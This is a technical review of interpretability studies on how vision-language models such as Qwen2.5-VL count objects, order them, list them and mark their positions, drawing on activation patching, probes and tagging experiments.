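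| The language model updates a running count, and the answer is the highest | 7 | 5 |

Replacing the first objects is the only intervention that distinguishes a running count from numbers that the encoder stored beforehand. The next table shows the results for both VLMs when the question comes after the image.

| Test | Objects moved | Qwen2.5-VL: expected answer | Qwen2.5-VL: original answer | InternVL3.5: expected answer | InternVL3.5: original answer |
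|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued count | 1 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| | 2 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| | 3 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Highest count | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| | 2 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| | 3 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Hasani and colleagues report causal influence scores between 0.22 and 0.51 for the continued count in Qwen2.5-VL. Announcing the counting task in the system prompt, before the image, raised the score from 0.22 to 0.33 with one object moved and made almost no difference with two or three. The model evidently forms some kind of tally even when the task isn't mentioned before the image. InternVL3.5 reached 0.59 with three objects moved, slightly above Qwen2.5-VL.

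When the source in a pair has exactly $k$ objects, the expected answer is the target's own number, so the two halves of the influence score cancel out. Including such pairs would lower the average.

The highest-count test gave a clearer result, with Qwen2.5-VL scoring 0.66 to 0.89 in the main experiments. This is hard to reconcile with simple addition, which predicts no change in either test. It also suggests testing Pang and colleagues' small Go-board model by swapping one stone's token for another's instead of masking it. That would show whether the model keeps a running count or adds up the stones at the end.

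Hasani and colleagues describe the counter as memoryless, meaning that it adds one to the latest number and ignores everything before it. The image results only partly fit this description. A memoryless counter should follow one transplanted object as readily as three, but with one object transplanted, both models kept their original answer more often than not. Some of the difference may arise because the expected answer gets smaller as $k$ rises, and both models do better with small numbers. The background may also still hold the target's old count and bias the answer toward it.

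Fixed numbers could also be part of the explanation. When the source has no more objects than the target, they would produce the target's original answer. Some of the original answers in the table could therefore come from this mechanism, but we can't tell how many from averages over all pairs.

### Separate counts for separate kinds

Hasani and colleagues found signs that the model keeps separate counts for different kinds of object. When the input grouped objects of the same kind together, CountScope assigned a higher average probability to the count within that kind than to the overall count, for both text and images.

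They also studied what happens when a kind of object reappears later in a list. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple contained "four", not "six", so the apple counter had reset. When only one other word interrupted the apples, the counter continued. They tested this resetting only on lists of words. In most pictures, the kinds alternate along the scan because a row of tokens crosses whatever objects are side by side. If the image counter also reset after longer interruptions, its count would leave out the objects that came before them.

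The VLMs' accuracy on mixed images gives little further support for separate counters. In images where some kinds of object repeat, and with the question placed last, Qwen2.5-VL counted a single kind correctly in 76.8 percent of cases and the overall total in 62.3 percent. Separate counters would explain the gap, but so could having fewer objects to count. Where every kind appeared only once, InternVL3.5 was more accurate on the overall total (93.9 percent) than on a single kind (79.2 percent).

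### Larger numbers in later layers

To see how the count develops with depth, Hasani and colleagues transplanted an object's activations only up to layer $L$ and let the model compute the remaining layers on the target prompt. With nine objects in the source image, the numbers from one to nine became readable one after another as $L$ rose from about 5 to about 16.

A relay from one object to the next would produce this order. At each layer, a token can only use what other tokens contained after the previous layer, so each step of the relay needs at least one layer. Eight steps over about 11 layers is roughly 1.4 layers per additional object. This range of layers also fits the finding in *Counting Circuits* that the image tokens lose their influence on the answer after about layer 15. At roughly 1.4 layers per object, a counter would run out of layers at around nine or ten objects.

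The same result suggests that the encoder doesn't write a finished number into each object's state. If it did, transplanting that state at the start of the language model should have been enough, since the later layers would process it as usual. However, the encoder could put part of the number into the surrounding background, and the language model might need a few layers to collect it. Small numbers would also become readable first if the model held an approximate quantity that became more precise with depth. Because Hasani and colleagues scaled each number's probabilities to their own maximum, the pattern doesn't show how reliably the model read the larger numbers.

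Steering also shifted latent counts. For shifts of one, two, three and four places, the influence scores in images were 0.47, 0.62, 0.33 and 0.25, compared with 0.60 to 0.85 in text. The edits were in layers 21 to 26. This is hard to reconcile with *Counting Circuits*, where replacing all of the same model's image tokens had little effect in such late layers. Different images and measures may explain the conflict, but it isn't clear what the late edits changed.

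### Lines that divide the image

If a model has too few layers to complete a long count, several short counts should work better than one long one. Hasani and colleagues divided images of 10 to 20 objects into four rows by drawing lines across them. They mentioned the counting task in the system prompt and asked Qwen2.5-VL for the total without any written reasoning.

| Image and prompt | Accuracy |
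|---|---|
| No lines | 10.0% |
| No lines, with step-by-step reasoning | 15.3% |
| Lines, without step-by-step reasoning | 50.4% |

They then read the number of objects in each row with CountScope. In the last three rows, the correct number had an average probability of 0.37 with lines and 0.18 without. In the first row, the lines made little difference. This is what we would expect if the count restarts at each line, because the count since the last restart and the count since the start of the image are the same in the first row and differ only from the second row on. If the lines merely helped the encoder to see the objects, the first row should have benefited as well.

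However, restarting the count at each row can't be the whole explanation. Twenty objects in four rows average five per row, so if the model answered with its highest latent count, it would give the number in the fullest row. To give the correct total, it must also add the rows together, and the highest-count account doesn't include that step.

Four vertical strips would be a useful comparison. The scan crosses all four strips in every row of tokens, so a counter that restarts at lines would restart repeatedly without finishing a strip. If vertical strips helped as much as horizontal rows, the improvement would probably have little to do with the scan.

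### The argument for a running counter

The claim that a VLM keeps a running count along the scan rests on four premises:

1. The model's state at each object contains a number that affects the answer.
2. This number is the object's place in the scan, and not something that merely goes along with it.
3. The language model produces the number by adding one to the number at the previous object.
4. The model answers with the last or highest number it has reached.

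The first premise has good support for small numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the highest-count test, transplanting a single object often changed the answer to the expected number, which an object indistinguishable from the others couldn't do. The same test also supports the fourth premise, except on the divided images.

The second is much weaker. Hasani and colleagues assigned the order of the objects by their scan position and never varied it, so later objects also lie lower and, within a row, further right. How far could location alone account for the latent counts? Suppose an image has five objects in random places, and a fraction $u$ of the scan comes before one of them. The number of other objects before it then follows a binomial distribution, and the best guess from $u$ alone is right with probability

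$$\int_0^1 \max_{0 \le j \le 4} \binom{4}{j} u^j (1-u)^{4-j}\, du \approx 0.50.$$

This holds for a fine grid, but a 3 by 3 image with five objects has so few cells that guessing the number from the cell alone is right 61 percent of the time. The average probability of the correct number in the CountScope table is 0.59. An accuracy isn't quite the same as an average probability, but the comparison shows that a model can get a good average without counting.

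The pattern across the objects is partial evidence against this explanation. Guessing from $u$ works best at the ends, with success rates of 0.67, 0.40, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.67 for the five objects in a fine grid. CountScope gave the third object's correct number a probability of 0.71, second only to the fifth's. Location alone would probably not produce such a high probability for the middle object. In the photographs, the probabilities for the last two objects, 0.29 and 0.21, are lower than location alone would allow.

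A model could have a true ordinal index without keeping a count. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes internal position labels with an intrinsic order, which the model follows row by row when it describes a scene. Such a label could mark an object as "the third" without the model counting the objects before it.

The encoder matters most for the third premise. Because it attends in every direction, it could give each object a number before the language model starts. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that the encoder passes on the order of objects, partly through the background, and the strips in *ResVision* showed that it preserves differences in how many objects there are.

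However, the continued-count test shows that the language model can change the numbers at later objects when it receives different states for the earlier ones. Fixed numbers can't explain an answer of seven in the example above. But the model could still rely mainly on the encoder when nobody intervenes, as with the backup order information that Cui, Prakash and colleagues found.

### An experiment that would decide

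Reordering the image tokens and reading the count at each object would distinguish between the explanations. A researcher would put the encoder's output tokens in column-by-column order, keep each token's position ids, and apply CountScope to every object. The target prompt would stay in its usual order so that the method of reading the count doesn't change.

In the 4 by 4 example (A in row 0, column 3; B in row 1, column 0; C in row 2, column 2), the objects then come in the order B, C, A. A running count built from the sequence should follow this new order, while a number from the encoder should stay with its token.

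A third possibility is that the language model determines the order from the position ids. The count at each object would then include that object and any with earlier ids, but the causal mask limits this to objects earlier in the sequence. After the change, B can attend to neither of the others, so its count would be 1. C can attend to B, which has earlier ids, so its count would be 2. A can attend to both, but neither has earlier ids than A, so its count would also be 1.

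| Edit | Count from the sequence (A, B, C) | Number from the encoder (A, B, C) | Count from the ids (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Tokens column by column, each with its own ids | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Tokens in place, row and column ids exchanged | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Rows and columns exchanged in the encoder's position code only | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

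The last line assumes that the encoder numbers objects row by row, which nobody has established. A mixture of mechanisms would give results between these predictions.

Switching from a row-by-row to a column-by-column scan reverses the order of objects on the diagonal from top right to bottom left, so their counts should reverse. Objects on the diagonal from top left to bottom right keep their order. If their latent counts become unreadable too, the edit has disrupted the model more generally. Comparing the two diagonals before any edit would also help separate count from horizontal position, since later objects lie further left on one diagonal and further right on the other.

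InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL would be better for testing position ids than Qwen2.5-VL, whose language model barely rotates its queries and keys from one column to the next. With Qwen3-VL, the researcher would also have to move the extra encoder features that enter the first language-model layers, as Cui and colleagues did when they reordered its tokens.

### Why a left–right mirror would not do

An alternative, mirroring the tokens or their ids from left to right, leaves most of the counting order intact. In the example, mirroring sends column $c$ to column $3 - c$.

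| Object | Normal index | Index after the mirror | Index column by column |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 10 |

All three indices change in the mirror, yet A still comes before B and B before C. The row decides which of two objects comes first, and the mirror changes no rows. It reverses only pairs in the same row. In an $n$ by $n$ grid, $n - 1$ of the other $n^2 - 1$ cells share an object's row, so two randomly placed objects change order with probability

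$$\frac{n-1}{n^2-1} = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is 20 percent for a 4 by 4 grid and 9 percent for a 10 by 10 grid. Scanning column by column reverses a pair whenever the lower object is further left. This happens with probability $(n-1)/(2(n+1))$, or 30 and 41 percent for the same grids. An unchanged set of latent counts after a mirror would therefore be compatible with every explanation in the table of predictions.

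### Position edits in counting tasks so far

No published study appears to have moved image tokens or edited their positions and then read the latent count at each object. Cui and colleagues came closest with a counting test in which they mirrored the encoder's column code. Mirroring the row code instead caused a larger drop in accuracy, 22.8 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 25.9 points in the 7B version. Mirroring the column ids in the language model changed accuracy by only 0.1 points in either model.

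Neither result settles whether there is a running count. A top–bottom mirror reverses the order of objects in different rows, but, as with the column mirror, the lost accuracy must come from some other damage. One plausible cause is that objects in photographs cover many patches, whose edges no longer meet when neighbouring patches swap sides but keep their pixels. The encoder may then detect object boundaries less accurately. The edit in the language model, by contrast, is very weak in Qwen2.5-VL, and even a stronger edit would leave most of the counting order unchanged.

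Cui and colleagues also reordered the tokens column by column, but only for questions about spatial relations. Few left–right answers changed, which at least suggests that the model can handle the reordering. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) describes masking and shuffling position encodings in Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Mono-InternVL. Its tests on single images cover spatial relations and object attributes, not counting.

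## The order in which models list and point to objects

The order in which a model names, points to or tags objects is visible, whereas a running count along the scan would be internal, and neither can be inferred from the other. By the time a VLM starts its answer, it can attend to every image token, so it can begin with any object. In the 4 by 4 example, a model could have latent counts of 1, 2 and 3 at A, B and C and still name C first. It could also name A, B and C in that order without having counted them, by searching the image again before each name.

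### Reading order on plain backgrounds

Models often list simple shapes in scan order, row by row from the upper left. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* describes a test in which Qwen2-VL-7B continued a numbered list of the four objects in an image. When the objects formed a 2 by 2 grid, the model named them in scan order in every test image. The tendency was weaker when the objects were in random places.

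Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, scattered shapes over a blank canvas, put a letter in each, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to list the letters inside certain shapes, such as the stars. The model named the right set of letters in 98.3 percent of images, but listed them strictly from left to right in only 8.3 percent. A rule that reads the shapes row by row matched the exact order of 79.7 percent of the lists. It starts with the topmost remaining shape, counts everything within 160 pixels below it as the same row, and goes through that row from left to right. Size made no difference, since the larger of two shapes came first in just under 50 percent of pairs.

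### Larger objects first in photographs

The same model gave a different result on photographs. Gandikota and colleagues showed it images from MS COCO and asked which animals, vehicles, pieces of furniture or objects each one contained. For every pair of categories the model named, they checked which rule predicted the order in which it named them.

| Rule | Share of pairs it orders correctly |
|---|---|
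| Larger first | 70.8% |
| More central first | 62.9% |
| Left first | 53.1% |
| Upper first | 49.4% |

The largest category came first in 63.2 percent of lists, compared with 40.6 percent expected by chance. In pairs where the larger category was to the right of the smaller one, the larger came first 68.7 percent of the time.

Mirroring the photographs reversed the order of 13.4 percent of object pairs, while darkening them slightly reversed 3.9 percent. If the order were strictly left to right, mirroring would have reversed nearly all pairs. Mirroring is a weaker test of row-by-row order because it leaves every object in the same row. The better evidence against that order is that the upper object came first only half the time. There could still be a weak preference for upper objects, partly cancelled by a preference for larger ones, since objects near the camera tend to be both larger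 and lower in the picture.

Qwen3-VL-8B receives its image tokens row by row in both experiments, so the scan order can't explain why it lists shapes in reading order but photographed objects by size. The idea that VLMs read images like text fits their output on plain layouts but isn't a general rule. Salience, or how much an object stands out, is a plausible alternative explanation for photographs, but Gandikota and colleagues measured only size and centrality, and didn't separate these from category or how easy an object is to recognise. The model could also have learned this order from captions that mention the main subject first.

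The two experiments also differ in that the shape lists name separate objects of one kind, while the photograph lists name each category once. Gandikota and colleagues treated all the objects in a category as one region, so five small sheep can count as larger than one dog. Their result therefore gives little evidence of the order in which a model would count the five sheep.

The prompt can also change the order in which the model lists objects. Gandikota and colleagues added a sentence to the question and compared the new list with the original. Asking for the objects in any order reversed 4.3 percent of pairs, asking for the most prominent object first reversed 16.1 percent, and asking for left to right reversed 21.0 percent. The left-to-right request raised the share of pairs in that order by only 14.7 points, so the model followed it loosely. Because the question came after the image,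 the model must have determined the new order in the later tokens, not in the image tokens.

### How the model picks the next object

Gandikota and colleagues used strips of six panels, each with a shape and a letter, to work out how Qwen3-VL-8B continues a list. When asked for the letter in each heart, the model normally answers from left to right. It writes a comma after each letter, and the researchers copied the model's state at that comma from one run into another.

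In the first run, the model had answered from panels 2 and 4. The second image had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had not yet answered anything. The next answer then depends on what the comma records:

| What the comma records | Next answer in the second image |
|---|---|
| Two answers are done | Panel 3, the third heart |
| Panels 2 and 4 are done | Panel 1, the first heart not in that set |
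| Everything up to panel 4 is done | Panel 6, the first heart after panel 4 |

When Gandikota and colleagues copied the comma's state at layer 20, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4 percent of cases. They call this record a cursor. When they copied the state at layers 13 to 18, the model mostly answered from panel 3, so the comma first holds a count of the answers already written and later a place in the image. This count tracks the model's own output, unlike the latent counts that Hasani and colleagues read at successive objects in the image.

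The model then lists the nearest unlisted matching panel after the cursor. When the researchers wrote only the second heart's letter into the answer, the model continued with the third in 92.8 percent of lists and went back to the first in 2.6 percent. When they wrote the third and then the first, it continued with the second in 95.6 percent.

Thirty-two attention heads, which the researchers call gaze heads, retrieve the content of the chosen panel. Copying these heads' queries from another run made the model answer about that run's panel in 74.0 percent of cases, while copying the queries of 32 random heads had no effect. In 83.6 percent of the lists for photographs, the gaze heads attended more to the object the model was about to name than to the one it had just named. When the researchers stopped the comma from attending to the word before it, the model named the same object again in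 79.6 percent of lists. The model evidently uses the text it has already written to keep track of its place in the list.

The number of layers limits a relay along the image tokens. Writing the answers down also avoids this limit, because each written answer enters the model again at the first layer and the model can work out its place again.

None of this requires scanning the image in reading order. When Gandikota and colleagues asked for the letters from right to left, the cursor moved in that direction. When they stopped 16 attention heads from attending to the instruction, the model returned to left-to-right order in 98.4 percent of lists. They also found the cursor in InternVL3-8B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, although Gemma's image tokens can attend to each other in both directions. The cursor also appeared when they replaced the picture with a written description of the panels, so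 at least part of the mechanism is used for lists in general.

Some models do have an internal default order, though. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* identifies an attention head in Qwen2-VL-7B that, while the model processes the words for one object, attends to the next object in reading order, even if the caption lists the objects in another order.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found something similar in Molmo-7B, a model trained to write the coordinates of each object before giving a total. The centre of the model's attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention for one point with that for a later point, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. When they substituted the attention for an earlier point, the model did not start again from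 there. The model therefore has both a default order and some record of what it has already counted. The order may come from its training data, which taught it to produce sequences of points.

### Counting with numbered tags

In *Getting to the Point* (2026), Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs either to give a count directly or to point to each object first by writing its coordinates. Pointing first improved counting accuracy on real images by up to 11.9 percent.

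Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested pointing without any training. They gave nine models a tool that draws numbered tags at the locations a model specifies. The tool does not recognise objects, so any misplaced tag is the model's error. A model can place many tags in one call. It then receives the tagged image with a request to check for missed objects and duplicates, and can make up to six calls before it answers.

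The table gives the percentage of exactly correct totals, first for direct answers and then for answers with tags. All models saw the same 240 images. The counting range is the largest number of dots up to which direct answers stay at least 80 percent correct.

| Model | Counting range | Up to 60 dots | Photographs with 8–80 objects | Photographs with 2–10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 / 94 | 52 / 45 | 89 / 87 |
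| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96 / 96 | 51 / 50 | 92 / 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72 / 62 | 24 / 21 | 74 / 82 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66 / 50 | 22 / 19 | 74 / 76 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54 / 28 | 14 / 12 | 59 / 68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48 / 18 | 12 / 12 | 67 / 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36 / 50 | 23 / 22 | 71 / 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48 / 36 | 25 / 32 | 66 / 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52 / 38 | 11 / 17 | 62 / 58 |

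The best recent models can count well over a hundred separate dots, so not all VLMs fail beyond a handful of objects. Crowded photographs are still hard, and even the two strongest Gemini models got only about 20 percent of totals right when there were 61 to 80 objects. Some of the counting ranges are very uncertain, and Grok 4.20's could be anywhere from 3 to 20.

A direct answer can involve more than a single pass through the image. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 1,720 on images with at least 40 dots, while the Qwen models used none. Gemini's high scores therefore don't show that image tokens can hold a count as high as 150. The models ran at low reasoning effort where available, and higher effort might change the ranking.

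Tags helped less than the comparison with a counting child would suggest. In photographs with few objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B showed a statistically clear gain. On dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 14 points, while GPT-5 mini lost 30. Jia and colleagues attribute much of this to imprecise pointing. When tags landed on an object, they typically missed its centre by 4 percent of the image's shorter side for GPT-5 mini and 0.16 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

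The order of the tags can affect the total only if the model uses the tags to get its answer. To check whether models do this, Jia and colleagues removed one correct tag after the model's first call without telling the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84 percent of trials and Flash-Lite in 57 percent. Both usually answered with the number of tags visible at the end, even when they had requested a different number.

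The researchers also allowed only one tag per call, so the model saw each tag before placing the next. They used 68 images with at least five dots.

| | Flash-Lite, several tags per call | Flash-Lite, one tag per call | Gemini 3.7 Flash, several tags per call | Gemini 3.7 Flash, one tag per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct totals | 54.4% | 51.5% | 94.1% | 85.3% |
| Dots without a tag | 14.6% | 43.6% | 2.3% | 67.9% |
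| Tags on empty background, per 100 dots | 21.6 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

When the models placed one tag per call, they made fewer stray marks but often stopped early. Gemini 3.7 Flash left two thirds of the dots untagged and still gave the right total for 85.3 percent of the images, so in many of these cases it must have used something other than the tags to get the answer. Visible pointing can be part of how a model counts in one setting but contribute little to the count in another.

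### Tagging in reverse

On the same 68 images, Jia and colleagues compared free tagging with tagging in two instructed orders, reading order (top left to bottom right) and its reverse. They ran each instructed order twice, because hosted models can give different answers to identical requests.

| Model | Correct, free order | Correct, reading order | Correct, reverse order | Same total when an order is repeated | Same total in opposite orders |
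|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.4% | 60.3% | 47.1% | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6% | 44.1% | 26.5% | 39.7% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.2% | 27.9% | 14.7% | 64.7% | 13.2% |

Reverse order lowered the three weaker models' accuracy by 13 to 18 points compared with reading order. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy barely changed, but it could already count all these dots without tags. Telling a model to use reading order did not reliably improve accuracy over letting it choose the order. Flash-Lite did somewhat better with the instruction, and Qwen3-VL-8B did worse.

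The simplest explanation for the drop is that these models are worse at producing coordinates in reverse. They also followed the reverse instruction less closely. To remove this difficulty, Jia and colleagues turned the images upside down and asked for ordinary reading order, so the model listed the dots in the opposite sequence while following a familiar instruction. Flash-Lite's accuracy recovered to 63.2 percent. Its totals for the upside-down and upright images still differed 9.6 percentage points more often than totals from repeated runs did, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a remaining effect of order.

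But turning an image also changes what the vision encoder receives. On a larger set that included photographs, Flash-Lite answered directly, without tagging, and gave the same answer for an image and its mirror image only 36.4 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, but it still makes the remaining 9.6 points hard to attribute to the order of the tags.

Even a clear effect of instructed order would not show that the model scans the image internally. A model could lose track of which objects it has tagged when working in reverse, whether or not it keeps a running count, while one that does keep a count could tag in any order once it has processed the whole image. If the prompt asked only for a total "from bottom to top", with no pointing and with the question after the image, the model would not have to produce coordinates. But any change in accuracy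 would still have to come from the tokens after the image, not from a change in the order of counting within the image tokens.

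## How the model marks which object is where

To name the next object in a list, or the object to the left of a mug, a model has to tell the objects apart and link each one to a place. Researchers have described two kinds of internal mark that could do this. An ordinal index marks an object's place in some order. A spatial ID is the part of an object word's activation that varies with the object's location in the image. For example, the vector for "dog" in a user's question differs depending on whether the dog is at the upper left or the lower right of the photograph.

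An ordinal index depends on where the other objects are, so it is not a raw coordinate. A spatial ID isn't one either, because it belongs to a word. Words have no location in the image, so the model must have moved the spatial information to the word.

### Third, rightmost and column 5

In a fixed row of three squares, the third from the left is always the rightmost and in the same column, so a model could find it by its order from the left, by its place at the right end, or by its column. In other layouts, these methods can pick out different squares.

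| Columns with squares | Square in question | Place from the left | Rightmost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | Column 5 | Third | Yes |
| 5, 7, 9 | Column 5 | First | No |
| 5, 7, 9 | Column 9 | Third | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Column 5 | Third | No |

A count of squares would also skip a triangle in the row, while an ordinal index would include it.

### First a location, then a colour

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of six coloured shapes in a 2 by 3 array and a caption that described five of them. The model had to describe the sixth. At each layer, the researchers projected the state of the caption's last token onto the two directions along which it varied most. States for different target locations separated most clearly in layers 19 and 20, and states for different colours and shapes in layers 23 to 27.

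They then looked for the attention heads responsible, using images of two objects, A and B, and a caption that already named A. They copied one head's output at the last token from another run and calculated

$$s = \big(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\big),$$

where $M(c)[a]$ is the model's score for its original answer $a$ before the patch, $c^*$ is the patched input and $a^*$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

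In one test, the other image showed the same two objects with their places swapped. B is the correct answer in both images and only its location differs, so a head that passes on location should direct the model to A's position in the original image and make it answer with A's colour. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. In the other test, a new object C took B's place. A head that passes on colour should then make the model answer with C's colour. The heads that did this were mainly in layers 21 to 27.

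The model also has to keep track of which locations the caption has already covered. Assouel and colleagues found attention heads for this mainly in layers 15 to 17. On average, these heads attend from the words for an object to that object's patches, which adds the object's location to the words' representations.

The most direct test edited the location marks themselves. The model had to name the colour of one of four shapes in a 2 by 2 grid. For two places A and B, the researchers averaged the difference between the keys of the image tokens there:

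$$D_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}\big[k_B - k_A\big]$$

They added this vector to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. When they did this from layer 21 on, the model named the other object's colour in 93 to 99 percent of cases. The edit was far less effective when they applied it only to the earlier layers or to all layers at once.

Because $D$ is an average over many images, it contains little information about any particular colour or shape. The model must therefore be selecting the object by something about its place. In a fixed grid, though, "upper right" and "second in reading order" are the same place, so this result doesn't show whether the model uses coordinates or order. Assouel and colleagues argue that the marks have an intrinsic order, since the model always started its list with the object that was given the mark of the first place. But coordinates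 would give the same result if the model habitually starts its lists at the upper left.

The marks are weaker when objects share colours and shapes, and the model makes more mistakes on those images. In a 4 by 4 grid, it described the missing object correctly in 79 percent of images with distinctive objects and 59 percent of images with shared features. Replacing the last token's state at layer 18 with the average state from distinctive images raised accuracy on the shared-feature images to 70 percent. The researchers used the average for the correct location, so the model only had to look up what was there. About half of the gap still remained, so weak location marks cannot explain all of it.

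### Strips across the background

Cui, Prakash and colleagues investigated whether the vision encoder or the language model produces these marks in Qwen2-VL (2 and 7 billion parameters), Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. Most of their images show three squares, shapes or small pictures in a row or column. A typical question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the red one.

Their patches of the last prompt token, described earlier, showed a sequence across layers close to the one Assouel and colleagues found. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the copied state carried an object's place in layers 20 to 22 and its colour from layer 23 on. The other four models went through the same three phases. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the middle phase, when the state carried place, ran from layer 22 to 25.

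Their probes also marked strips across the background, which were vertical when the squares were in a row and horizontal when they were in a column. In a row, for example, the probes labeled the background above and below the left square "left" too. Because these probes read the tokens as they left the encoder, this suggests that the position information came from the encoder or something before it.

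To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers exchanged strips between two images. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the second has them reversed. The researchers replaced the strip around each square in the first image with the strip around the same-coloured square in the second. Each colour stayed at the same place in the sequence, with the same position id, so only the encoder's traces of location changed. When asked for the square on the left, Qwen2-VL-7B now answered "blue" instead of "red". The exchange also worked inside the language model until around layer 23, when the last token had already received the information needed to answer.

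Exchanging only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues conclude that the order information is spread over the image, not just the objects. However, the comparison with the strip exchange is uneven. Qwen2-VL-7B's images had 12 by 12 tokens, each square covered four of them, and the strips were four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height, the strip exchange replaces 96 of the 144 tokens and the square exchange replaces eight. Exchanging only the squares also leaves the background in its old arrangement, so the squares' tokens could encode their location but have less influence on the answer than the background. Exchanging the background alone would show how much it contributes without the squares.

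The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips in the tokens that enter the language model had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 on did. Cui, Prakash and colleagues attribute this to DeepStack, which adds more encoder features in the first layers and would restore the original arrangement. In Gemma-3-4B, swapping the encoder's output did not change the answers for squares in a column. In Pixtral-12B, swapping had an effect only in layers 8 to 17, so its language model seems to compute the order. Pixtral answered only 55 to 63 percent of the synthetic questions correctly, compared with at least 96 percent for the other models.

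### Columns or order in the encoder

Background tokens could form a strip by encoding either the nearest object's position or just their own column number. Cui, Prakash and colleagues traced the strips through the encoders of two models. Gemma's encoder starts by adding a learned vector for each location. A probe applied at that point, before any attention layer, already classified the squares perfectly and gave background tokens in the same column a probability of 0.90 for the matching label, against 0.20 elsewhere. Tokens have not yet exchanged any information at that stage, so these strips can't contain information about objects and would also appear in an empty image.

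Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder uses 2D-RoPE, so location can enter the patch vectors only through attention. The first probe was right 29 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. Accuracy rose to 91 percent by layer 5 and 100 percent by layer 10, and the strips appeared as it rose.

Squares placed on a diagonal produced diagonal strips. A linear probe that reads row and column numbers would produce the same strips, because adding or subtracting the two numbers is a linear operation. The shape of the strips is therefore weak evidence for an ordinal index.

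Better evidence comes from the first two layouts in the table above, in which the square in column 5 is third in one image and first in the other. Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained one probe on both layouts. A probe using only the column could get the other four squares right but would have to guess for the two in column 5, so it would average five out of six, or 83 percent. Accuracy at Gemma's first layer was 80.8 percent, as expected if that layer encodes only columns. By layer 10, it was 99.3 percent in Gemma and 99.9 percent in Qwen2-VL-7B. Both encoders therefore add some information about where the other squares are.

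Column information remains as well. A probe trained only on the left-hand layout and tested on the right-hand one was correct at most 10 percent of the time in Gemma and 17 to 60 percent in Qwen2-VL-7B. If the models represented only order, the probe would have transferred perfectly.

They then tested which kind of information the language model uses. The column numbers in this example are invented, but the design is theirs.

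| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | Column 5, first | Column 7, second | Column 9, third |
| Image that supplies the strips | Column 5, third | Column 3, second | Column 1, first |
| After exchanging the red and blue strips | Column 5, third | Column 7, second | Column 1, first |

The rightmost square in the original image is blue. After the exchange, a model that uses order should answer "red", and one that compares columns should answer "green". The model gave both answers substantial probability, so the encoder's output contains both kinds of information and the language model uses both.

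Every image in these tests had three squares, so the third square was always the rightmost. The results therefore distinguish "third" from "column 5" but not from "rightmost". A token that encodes that there is a square to its left and none to its right would pass every test without representing a number. Testing rows of different lengths, like the last layout in the earlier table, would show whether the model's representations of the third of three squares and the third of five have anything in common.

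### The language model's backup

When Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the order information from the encoder's output, accuracy on the squares fell from 100 to 60 percent in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98 to 57 percent in Gemma. On small pictures of objects, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell to 19 percent, which is below chance.

The researchers repeated the exchange of the squares' tokens in this impaired state. This time it changed the answer, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B and layers 12 to 23 of Qwen3-VL-8B. Since the encoder no longer supplied any information about order, the language model must have produced it in those layers and placed it on the objects' own tokens. This information was almost purely relative. In the test with the red, green and blue squares, the model gave the answer based on order and hardly ever the one based on columns. Some of these results rest on few images, because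 the researchers could use only questions that the impaired model still answered correctly.

The scan order may explain why the backup was stronger for squares in a column than for squares in a row. Each square covers two rows of tokens, so the scan crosses three side-by-side squares in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. When the squares are stacked, the order is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and each square is complete before the next begins. The Qwen2-VL language model probably also distinguishes rows better than columns, if it uses the same frequencies as Qwen2.5-VL.

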